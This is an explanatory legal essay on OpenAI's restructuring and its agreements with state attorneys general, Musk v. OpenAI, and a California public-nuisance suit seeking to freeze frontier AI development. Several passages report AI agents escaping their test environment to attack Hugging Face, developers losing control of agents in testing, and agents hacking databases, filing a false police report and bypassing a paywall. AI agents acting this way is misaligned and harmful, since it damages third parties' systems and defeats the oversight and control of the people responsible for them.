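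A week later, Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that "control" might mean very little. A controlling shareholder elects a company's directors but does not run the company. PBC directors have to balance profit against the mission whoever elected them, so if the nonprofit fired a director for choosing profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty. Not For Private Gain added that in more than a decade no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. It asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above every other interest, and for either stronger nonprofit powers or another way to enforce the clause.

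OpenAI answered the California coalition on 15 May. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google up to $75 billion. It also said that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that those who invested had demanded changes to it. Finally, it argued that the nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for a large shareholding and could become the best-resourced charity in history.

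OpenAI denied diverting any charitable assets. It said these assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the subsidiary, which the nonprofit still owned, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it handed over in 2019. It cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, as an example of a charity that lawfully controls a business.

These were reasonable answers to the charge of past wrongdoing. OpenAI also complained that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring plan "that is not being contemplated", which was true on 15 May but not on 9 April, when they filed. It said that the criticisms echoed those of competitors, above all Musk, and later pursued that suspicion by subpoenaing several critics. It also confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Not For Private Gain had feared.

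### The October agreements

Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, with most of the same terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. The California text has 21 numbered commitments, including one to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

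The most important one changes the directors' duties. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) published, the PBC's board must decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, giving no weight to shareholders' financial interests. If a model would earn billions but posed a serious danger to the public, the directors could not weigh the revenue against the danger. On all other issues, they still balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule leaves out lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

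The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee got an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety. It can require precautions and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the PBC's board meetings but may not serve on that board. The limits of the committee's power are hard for outsiders to judge because the memorandum defines them partly by existing practice and an unpublished board document from September 2024.

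The states also get regular information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

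But an attorney general who objected after receiving notice would have no veto and would have to persuade a court, which under the memorandum is San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares that its own board may choose to give up. The terms apply only to California and OpenAI, so the groups that had campaigned for them gained no right to enforce them.

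The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, but lost its claim to profits above the caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit got a good deal. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, though the 26% stake alone creates much the same temptation.

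| Issue | What critics asked for | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | Mission first in all decisions | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise balance |
| Nonprofit's control | Open letter: keep it. Public Citizen: move it to independent charities | PBC runs the business | Foundation appoints and can remove directors; its committee can halt releases |
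| Attorneys general's oversight | Keep their power over the whole enterprise | Power over the separate nonprofit only | Power over the Foundation's decisions, plus regular meetings and 21 days' notice |
| Investors' profits | Open letter: keep the caps | Ordinary shares; caps not mentioned | No caps |
| AGI, once built | Nonprofit governs it | Not mentioned | No special right for the Foundation |
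| Stop-and-assist promise | Keep it | Not mentioned | PBC publishes the Charter as its principles |
| Charity's assets | Public Citizen and the California coalition: give them to independent charities | Stay with OpenAI's nonprofit | Stay with the Foundation |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. That seems about right. Compared with OpenAI's previous structure, the nonprofit lost day-to-day management of the company and its exclusive claim to AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. Other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

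The stop-and-assist promise is weaker than the table suggests. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the "key concessions", but the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include it. Not For Private Gain concedes that the promise does not legally bind the company unless the Charter is in the certificate. California's memorandum commits the PBC only to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use".

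### How much credit do the nonprofits deserve?

The official accounts mostly credit the state attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI made "several changes" because of its discussions with the two offices. Both the attorneys general and OpenAI had reasons to give this account, since elected officials like to take credit and a company would probably rather be seen cooperating with a state than giving in to critics.

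The dates support the officials, at least against the open letter, because both inquiries were under way months before it appeared. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of OpenAI's plans. The Markup (2025) reported that California's office wrote to OpenAI that December to ask how it would transfer assets out of the charity.

Public Citizen is more likely to have prompted California's inquiry. It had written to Bonta three times by June 2024. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start around April 2024, before the restructuring was news. But his figure may be approximate, and the timing alone doesn't show that the letters prompted the inquiry.

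Musk's actions make the campaign's effect even harder to isolate. He was already suing OpenAI when he led a $97.4 billion bid for control of it in February 2025. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI therefore had a self-interested reason to keep the nonprofit in control two months before the open letter, Not For Private Gain, which mentions the report in a footnote. Musk's bid was also more than three times the $30 billion stake then reportedly under discussion for the nonprofit, so it may have helped increase the stake the nonprofit eventually received. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit, as Reuters reported, but OpenAI still had to defend itself in court against the claim that it was abandoning its charitable purpose.

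The clause on safety decisions is the best evidence that the nonprofits influenced the terms. It bars directors from considering shareholders' interests in those decisions. A company defending itself against a takeover needs voting rights, but it doesn't need a restriction like that. Not For Private Gain requested one in the certificate of incorporation on 12 May. Three days later OpenAI was still describing an ordinary PBC, whose directors would balance shareholders' interests against the mission, but by October it had accepted a narrower version of the request in the certificate. The attorneys general had their own lawyers, who might well have thought of the clause themselves, but it is similar enough to the request that the letters probably had some influence.

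The demand to move the charity's assets elsewhere failed, despite six letters from Public Citizen and a petition from more than 50 organisations. Meeting it would have required the officials to take the nonprofit away from OpenAI, probably after a long court fight. But they could get the safety clause by negotiating with a company that needed to finish restructuring by the end of the year.

### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

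In November 2025 Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would "file a lawsuit" if she had to. Disputes in the first year have mostly been about whether OpenAI was following the spirit of the agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published about a year after the deal, complains that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. These nine are therefore supposed to supervise the company for the charity while also looking after the company's shareholders.

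The agreements allow this overlap, but they required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, and the appointment clearly meets Delaware's version. California's version says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. That would be a strange point to litigate, though, because Not For Private Gain had hoped for a new director with relevant expertise.

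One critique, the *OpenAI Report Card*, says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but California's memorandum contains no such term. Not For Private Gain had listed proper staffing as a sign of good faith to watch for, because part-time directors can't oversee a company with thousands of employees by themselves.

The report card also objects to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, which came about two months after the restructuring deal. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, according to evidence from Musk's lawsuit. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not specify their contents, and it lets the PBC's board decide which of its own members are independent. The contract may therefore be better evidence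 that these terms are weak than that OpenAI broke them.

The committee faced a more serious test in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have prevented this because the models were unreleased. But the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", which should include testing. According to the report card, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, one of its safety teams, shortly before the attack.

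On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in the memorandum to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

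The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance statute, not the charity law behind the memorandum. One likely reason is that the state can seek civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, while the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms.

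## What did Musk v. OpenAI decide about the charity's promises?

The case decided very little about the charity's promises. In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise to operate as a charity, or had broken one. Some of the judge's earlier rulings are more useful to other plaintiffs than the verdict, especially her view that a donor may sue.

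Elon Musk's lawsuit became the main court test of the charity argument because hardly anyone else could bring one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to sue but chose to negotiate, and the nonprofits worried about AI had no right to enforce OpenAI's charitable trust. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, which let him claim an interest in how it used its assets, and he could afford years of litigation. Safety advocates who wanted a judge to hear their arguments had to raise them through his case, even though he owned a competing AI company.

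### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024. His main evidence was what OpenAI's founders told him while he was funding them. Much of it appears in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In September 2017, Musk emailed the founders that he would give nothing more until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances. But that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". In 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into a new for-profit subsidiary.

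Musk's lawyers tried several legal theories on these facts. The most obvious was breach of contract, but there was no signed agreement, so they had to argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract. At a hearing in February 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that tens of millions of dollars was a lot to hand over "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported. That October she made Musk choose between his claims for breach of implied contract and unjust enrichment, and he dropped the contract claim.

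A plaintiff can claim unjust enrichment without an agreement, by arguing that the defendants gained something they cannot fairly keep. The usual remedy is to make them give it up. Musk argued that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had grown rich from a project he had funded as a charity.

His third theory, breach of charitable trust, mattered most to the safety groups. A donor creates a charitable trust by showing an intention to create it, handing over property, and specifying a charitable purpose. Musk said his emails and donations had done this. He was therefore claiming a trust over only his own gifts, whereas the nonprofits had argued to the attorneys general that OpenAI's founding documents bound everything it owned.

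### How OpenAI answered

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because he had not given it the cash directly. His money had gone first through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds. These funds legally own what a donor pays in, and the donor can only advise them on where to send it. OpenAI also argued that there was no charitable trust to enforce, that nobody had made Musk a false promise on which he could reasonably rely, and that his fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late. At trial, its lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*.

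Musk's own conduct gave OpenAI arguments against him. In 2017 he had suggested that it "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", though he also insisted in those discussions that it remain a philanthropic project. He founded xAI in 2023, the year before he sued. In February 2025 he led the $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, which OpenAI called a "sham bid" in a counterclaim that April. According to Star Tribune (2025), OpenAI also alleged that Musk had taken the figure from 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

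Musk could be right about the law even though he is a competitor, and his motives don't change what Altman told him in 2017. But the bid made it easy for OpenAI to describe the whole case as sabotage.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring until trial, and for three other orders. On 4 March, Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Two of them concerned competition, and she thought the evidence for those was poor. For example, xAI said that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals, but xAI could not produce a statement from any investor and had itself raised more than $11 billion.

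The request to stop the restructuring came much closer to succeeding. Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's donations on these terms. But there was evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chances of proving a trust or a contract a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

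The judge then found that if Musk did prove a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. It would not be unfair to hold OpenAI to its existing structure for a short time, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that a nonprofit causes serious and irreparable harm when it uses the public's money, in the form of tax deductions, to pay for becoming a for-profit. She offered to hold a trial on the restructuring that autumn if the other claims waited, but the trial was eventually delayed until the following spring.

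Safety advocates disagreed about how much to read into this. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the judge doubted Musk's standing but signalled that the attorneys general, whose standing nobody questioned, might have a good case. The pseudonymous post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* replied that her remarks about the public interest all depended on the words "if a trust was created". Joseph Grundfest, a law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), said there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but the judge needed more evidence.

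The post reads the ruling correctly. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion, so her doubts were about whether the trust existed. Lovely still had a point about the attorneys general, but for a different reason. They did not need Musk's emails, because under *Holt* a charity's stated purpose binds its assets even if no donor wrote to its founders.

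Musk's last request concerned a self-dealing claim under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim altogether because neither Musk nor his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis was a current director, officer or member of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not made either of them a relator.

### The safety advocates' briefs

Encode had filed its amicus brief in December 2024, while the injunction was still undecided. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) records that Musk consented to the filing and that OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode addressed the public interest, which a judge has to consider before granting an injunction that would affect people other than the parties, and avoided discussing what anyone had promised Musk.

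Encode began with the risk of extinction, but added that a judge need not believe in it to accept that the public has an interest in safe AI. It then compared the legal duties of charity and PBC boards. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals". The directors of a PBC owe the public no duty. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for its investors could lawfully keep the stop-and-assist promise. It also quoted a 2022 text message in which Altman said that the capped-profit structure would let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power the nonprofit would lose.

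Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI is itself a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned its investors that money might not matter much in a world with AGI, so a large payment would be odd compensation for giving up that control. Four months later, the Not For Private Gain letter made much the same argument to the attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, who signed Encode's brief as its lawyer, also helped with the letter.

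The judge accepted Encode's brief, but it had little visible effect. Her order does not mention Encode, and it discusses the dangers of AI only when describing Musk's allegations and emails. When she discussed the public interest, she relied on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and the tax deductions. That may be the more useful lesson for safety groups, since a judge can find a public interest in protecting charitable money without taking a view on how dangerous AGI would be.

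Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed next, on 11 April 2025. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them there, according to Fortune (2025), and recounted meetings and memos in which its leaders had made commitments to staff. One of them, Todor Markov, said the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

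Gonzalez Rogers refused the employees' brief, which came after her ruling on the injunction and mostly offered facts. Facts about who promised what normally come from sworn witnesses whom the other side can question, and an amicus brief bypasses that process. The refusal is still unfortunate, because the employees knew far more than Encode did about how OpenAI had treated its mission internally.

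### May a donor sue?

After a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment and returned to the question of standing. OpenAI argued that a donor to a charitable trust cannot enforce the trust's terms. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and expanded on her earlier footnote.

She began with *Holt*, where Traynor had mentioned in passing that donors who direct how a charity should use their contributions have an interest in the trust. Her closest precedent was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery and UCLA allegedly failed to appoint anyone qualified. A California appeal court let the donor sue even though the attorney general had not. She also cited the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law by legal scholars that courts often follow. It lists the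 person who created a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

This is generous to donors. Section 5142, the California statute on who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, does not list them as such. The donor in the UCLA case had also written conditions into the gift, including one that would have moved the endowment to another medical school, while Musk had only emails and had paid through intermediaries. Another judge might give those differences more weight, and a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts. Still, a foundation that funds an AI charity now has a decent argument that it can sue if the charity abandons its purpose. The argument would be much stronger if the foundation stated that purpose in a grant agreement.

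To defeat the motion, Musk only had to show that there was something for a trial to decide, and the judge had to read the evidence in his favour at that stage, so the ruling did not mean that he was right. She also dismissed two of his three claims against Microsoft, leaving the claim that it had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

### A verdict on the calendar

Shortly before trial, Musk changed the remedies he sought. In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) accused him of "sandbagging" it with remedies he had earlier disowned. When the trial opened on 27 April, he wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure, Altman and Brockman to lose their positions, and more than $130 billion to go to OpenAI's own nonprofit, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). These remedies were closer to what an attorney general might have sought,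 but Musk requested them very late, and California had already suspected him of wanting the assets for himself.

Gonzalez Rogers chose not to split the trial, so under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), the jury would hear the whole case and also decide whether Musk had brought each claim in time. The nine jurors therefore heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's founding, Altman's brief dismissal and Brockman's notes. On 18 May they reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

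The jury found that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were filed too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The first two dates are three and two years before Musk sued. The third probably applied to Microsoft, which he did not add to the case until November 2024.

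Musk argued that the limitations period should start only when he discovered the misconduct, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that no juror accepted this. That is unsurprising, because Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". His best reply was that OpenAI had apparently never told him how high the cap on profits was, or that it had moved nearly everything out of the nonprofit.

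### Questions the verdict left open

The jury found that any claim Musk had was too old, and it could do so without believing that anyone had stolen anything. Musk therefore misread the verdict when he wrote afterward that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's supporters would be equally wrong to call the verdict a vindication.

So it is still unknown whether emails like Musk's can create a charitable trust and, if they can, whether OpenAI broke that trust in 2019, when it moved its staff and technology into the subsidiary, or in its later deals with Microsoft. Nobody decided whether the October 2025 restructuring was a separate breach with its own time limit. The jury reached neither the claim against Microsoft nor OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes as an accusation that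 Musk had tried to poach its staff for a rival AI business.

The time limit that defeated Musk would not necessarily stop the state from suing. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives California's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so he could probably still challenge the 2019 transfer. He seems unlikely to try, since he negotiated terms with OpenAI in 2025.

The verdict is discouraging for donors. OpenAI changed gradually, with a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, an exclusive licence for Microsoft in 2020 and much larger investments after that. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in charge and the mission still came first. But waiting until the change was unmistakable, as Musk says he did, risked missing the deadline to sue. A donor in that position would do better to write to the charity at the first worrying step and ask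 it to sign an agreement extending the deadline.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, saying that the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities". A trial verdict about dates creates no such precedent, but an appeal ruling on donors' standing to sue might create an important one. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Findings of fact, such as when a plaintiff learned something, are hard to overturn on appeal.

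It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. In July 2026 International Business Times Australia reported that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets. Musk may also have to wait, because the trial covered only the first phase of the lawsuit and a party can normally appeal only after a judgment that resolves all the claims.

### The petition to California

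The week after the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of AI, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI under section 5233, the self-dealing rule that Musk had lacked standing to use. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition objected to the contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which it said Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever were investors.

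The coalition asked Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office, to compel the company to produce documents, and to confirm that its new structure could restrain its executives. The coalition cited Musk's lawsuit in support. The request made sense tactically because Bonta can use section 5233 without anyone's permission, and the contract was only months old, so the delay that defeated Musk's case was not a problem.

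But the legal argument has weaknesses. Section 5233 covers only the charity's own transactions in which a director has an interest, and only two of the four investors, Altman and D'Angelo, appear to have been directors of the nonprofit. If the for-profit company signed the contract, Bonta would also have to persuade a judge to treat the contract as the nonprofit's transaction.

Bonta does not appear to have responded publicly, and his November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other statutes.

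## Can building dangerous AI be a public nuisance?

Building dangerous AI can plausibly be a public nuisance in California, at least when a company's own AI agents attack other people's computers. But the four nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 want a judge to use nuisance law to freeze the most advanced AI development at five companies, and no earlier nuisance case comes close to that. Unlike the charity cases, their claim doesn't depend on what a company's founders promised, so it can reach Google and Meta, which never claimed to be charities.

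### What the plaintiffs want

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Their lawyers include Platkin and Whitmer. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) lists seven defendants in five groups: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's company and foundation, and two SpaceX Super Intelligence entities.

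The 63-page complaint makes a single claim, under the UCL, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, writes that the plaintiffs want an injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026. The injunction would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable AI.

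Under the first order, the companies could keep selling their existing models and presumably make them cheaper or safer. But a judge would need a way to decide whether a new model was "more capable", and a model can be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at biology. The judge would also have to decide whether a company's "most advanced" system could be one it had built but not released, like the models that attacked Hugging Face. And if the order held each company to its own best model, companies that were behind could not catch up.

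The second order targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A judge might find this narrower order easier to justify, but it could be harder to enforce because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and there is no obvious point at which helping with research becomes directing it.

### The facts they allege

After describing the Hugging Face attack, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They also cite reports that several companies were investigating thousands of similar events.

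These incidents vary in seriousness, and getting past a paywall is far from catastrophic. All the incidents listed at the start of the complaint involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX will probably ask what their own models have done.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the defendants themselves. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind wrote in a paper that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs also rely on the warning about uninsurable harm in Anthropic's share prospectus, and on employees who resigned over safety.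 One of them, the former OpenAI safety official David Robinson, described the risks as worse than a nuclear meltdown, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, which makes these quotations more useful in court than warnings from outsiders. Some are still weak evidence. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it sounds like a joke because he added that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. Amodei's estimate is harder to dismiss because he runs one of the companies, although "really, really badly" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

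The plaintiffs conclude that the companies have no realistic plan for controlling systems they don't fully understand. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but objects that incomplete understanding is not the same as lack of control. Nobody can predict everything about an aircraft or a drug either, yet regulators allow both.

### A law that borrows other laws

The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices covers violations of other laws, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999). For example, California's statute on AI training data has no enforcement provision of its own, and LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, expects the state to enforce it through the UCL.

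The November plaintiffs borrow public nuisance, and the argument has several steps:

1. Civil Code section 3479 defines a nuisance. It includes anything "injurious to health", or that obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property.
2. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community, or any considerable number of people, at the same time. It need not affect them all equally.
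3. Creating a public nuisance is a crime in California, so a business practice that creates one is unlawful.
4. The UCL lets a judge enjoin anyone who engages in an unlawful practice, has engaged in one or "proposes to engage" in one.

According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs apply this reasoning to five practices. Two concern development, namely recursive self-improvement and building AGI or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. A judge could easily accept the claim about hacking and reject the one about AGI, but the freeze the plaintiffs want depends mostly on the claims about development.

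The plaintiffs also seem to have a fallback if the judge decides that AI development isn't a nuisance, because they can still argue that it is "unfair" under the UCL. A practice can be unfair without breaking any law, but some California appeal courts require it to offend a public policy found in a specific statute or in the constitution. This probably explains why the plaintiffs, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, accuse the companies of violating three California public policies: promoting safe frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

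They probably didn't sue for public nuisance because section 3493 lets a private person do so only if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself". If somebody blocks a road, every driver has to take a detour, but only someone like a shopkeeper whose entrance can't be reached has a special injury. A nonprofit that fears a global catastrophe is like the drivers, because everyone else faces the same harm.

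Under the UCL, a private plaintiff must instead have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, but the loss doesn't have to differ in kind from everyone else's. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work, which may or may not be enough. Limits on who may enforce a law do not automatically apply to a UCL claim based on violations of that law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law.

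The companies have a decent reply, because *Cel-Tech* also held that nobody may use the UCL where another law actually bars the claim, and "but not otherwise" in section 3493 looks a lot like a bar. The plaintiffs probably have the better reading, since section 3493 restricts public nuisance suits and they are suing for unfair competition. But the rule dates from 1872, and a judge may be reluctant to let plaintiffs avoid it by relabeling the same complaint.

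### Does AI development fit the definition?

The nuisance must first interfere with a right that the public holds in common, such as the right to clean air or a passable road, rather than one that belongs to each person individually, such as the right not to have one's house burgled. According to Boston 25 News, the plaintiffs allege a danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. These allegations closely follow the wording of section 3479. An engineered pandemic would clearly interfere with public health, but breaking into a single company's servers looks more like a wrong against that company. This is a problem for the plaintiffs because none of the plainly public harms has happened, and most of the harms that have happened look private.

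The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. The California Supreme Court explained both words in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), in which San Jose obtained an injunction against gang members who had taken over a four-block neighbourhood. An interference is substantial if an ordinary person would find it seriously annoying or intolerable. It is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct.

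The companies will argue that their work is useful, and even the California Department of Justice, in its own lawsuit against OpenAI, accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. The nonprofits can answer that their freeze would not affect existing models, so the judge should count only the extra benefits of more capable ones. That is a good answer, but the companies can reply that most of the value lies in those extra benefits. They may also point to the voluntary accord on AI standards and controls that industry leaders signed with President Trump in September. Athrappully quotes the plaintiffs' response to this kind of argument, which is that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

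California courts also require knowledge of the danger, at least when they hold the seller of a product responsible for a nuisance. The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs most on this point, because the companies can hardly claim they didn't know about the danger. They can still argue that they knew only that harm was possible. A chief executive's belief that there is a 25% chance of disaster is different from a company's knowledge that its product poisons children.

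Finally, the conduct must be a substantial factor in causing the harm. This is easiest to show when a company's AI agents break into something during the company's own tests. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the developer can still dispute causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

Causation is much harder to show when a criminal misuses a model. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), California cities and counties sued gun makers under public nuisance law and the UCL, the two laws that the nonprofits combine. The Court of Appeal rejected both claims because nothing connected the companies' sales practices to the guns that reached criminals. A future bioweapon adds another difficulty because nobody can say today which company's model, if any, would help make it.

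### Paint, opioids and social media

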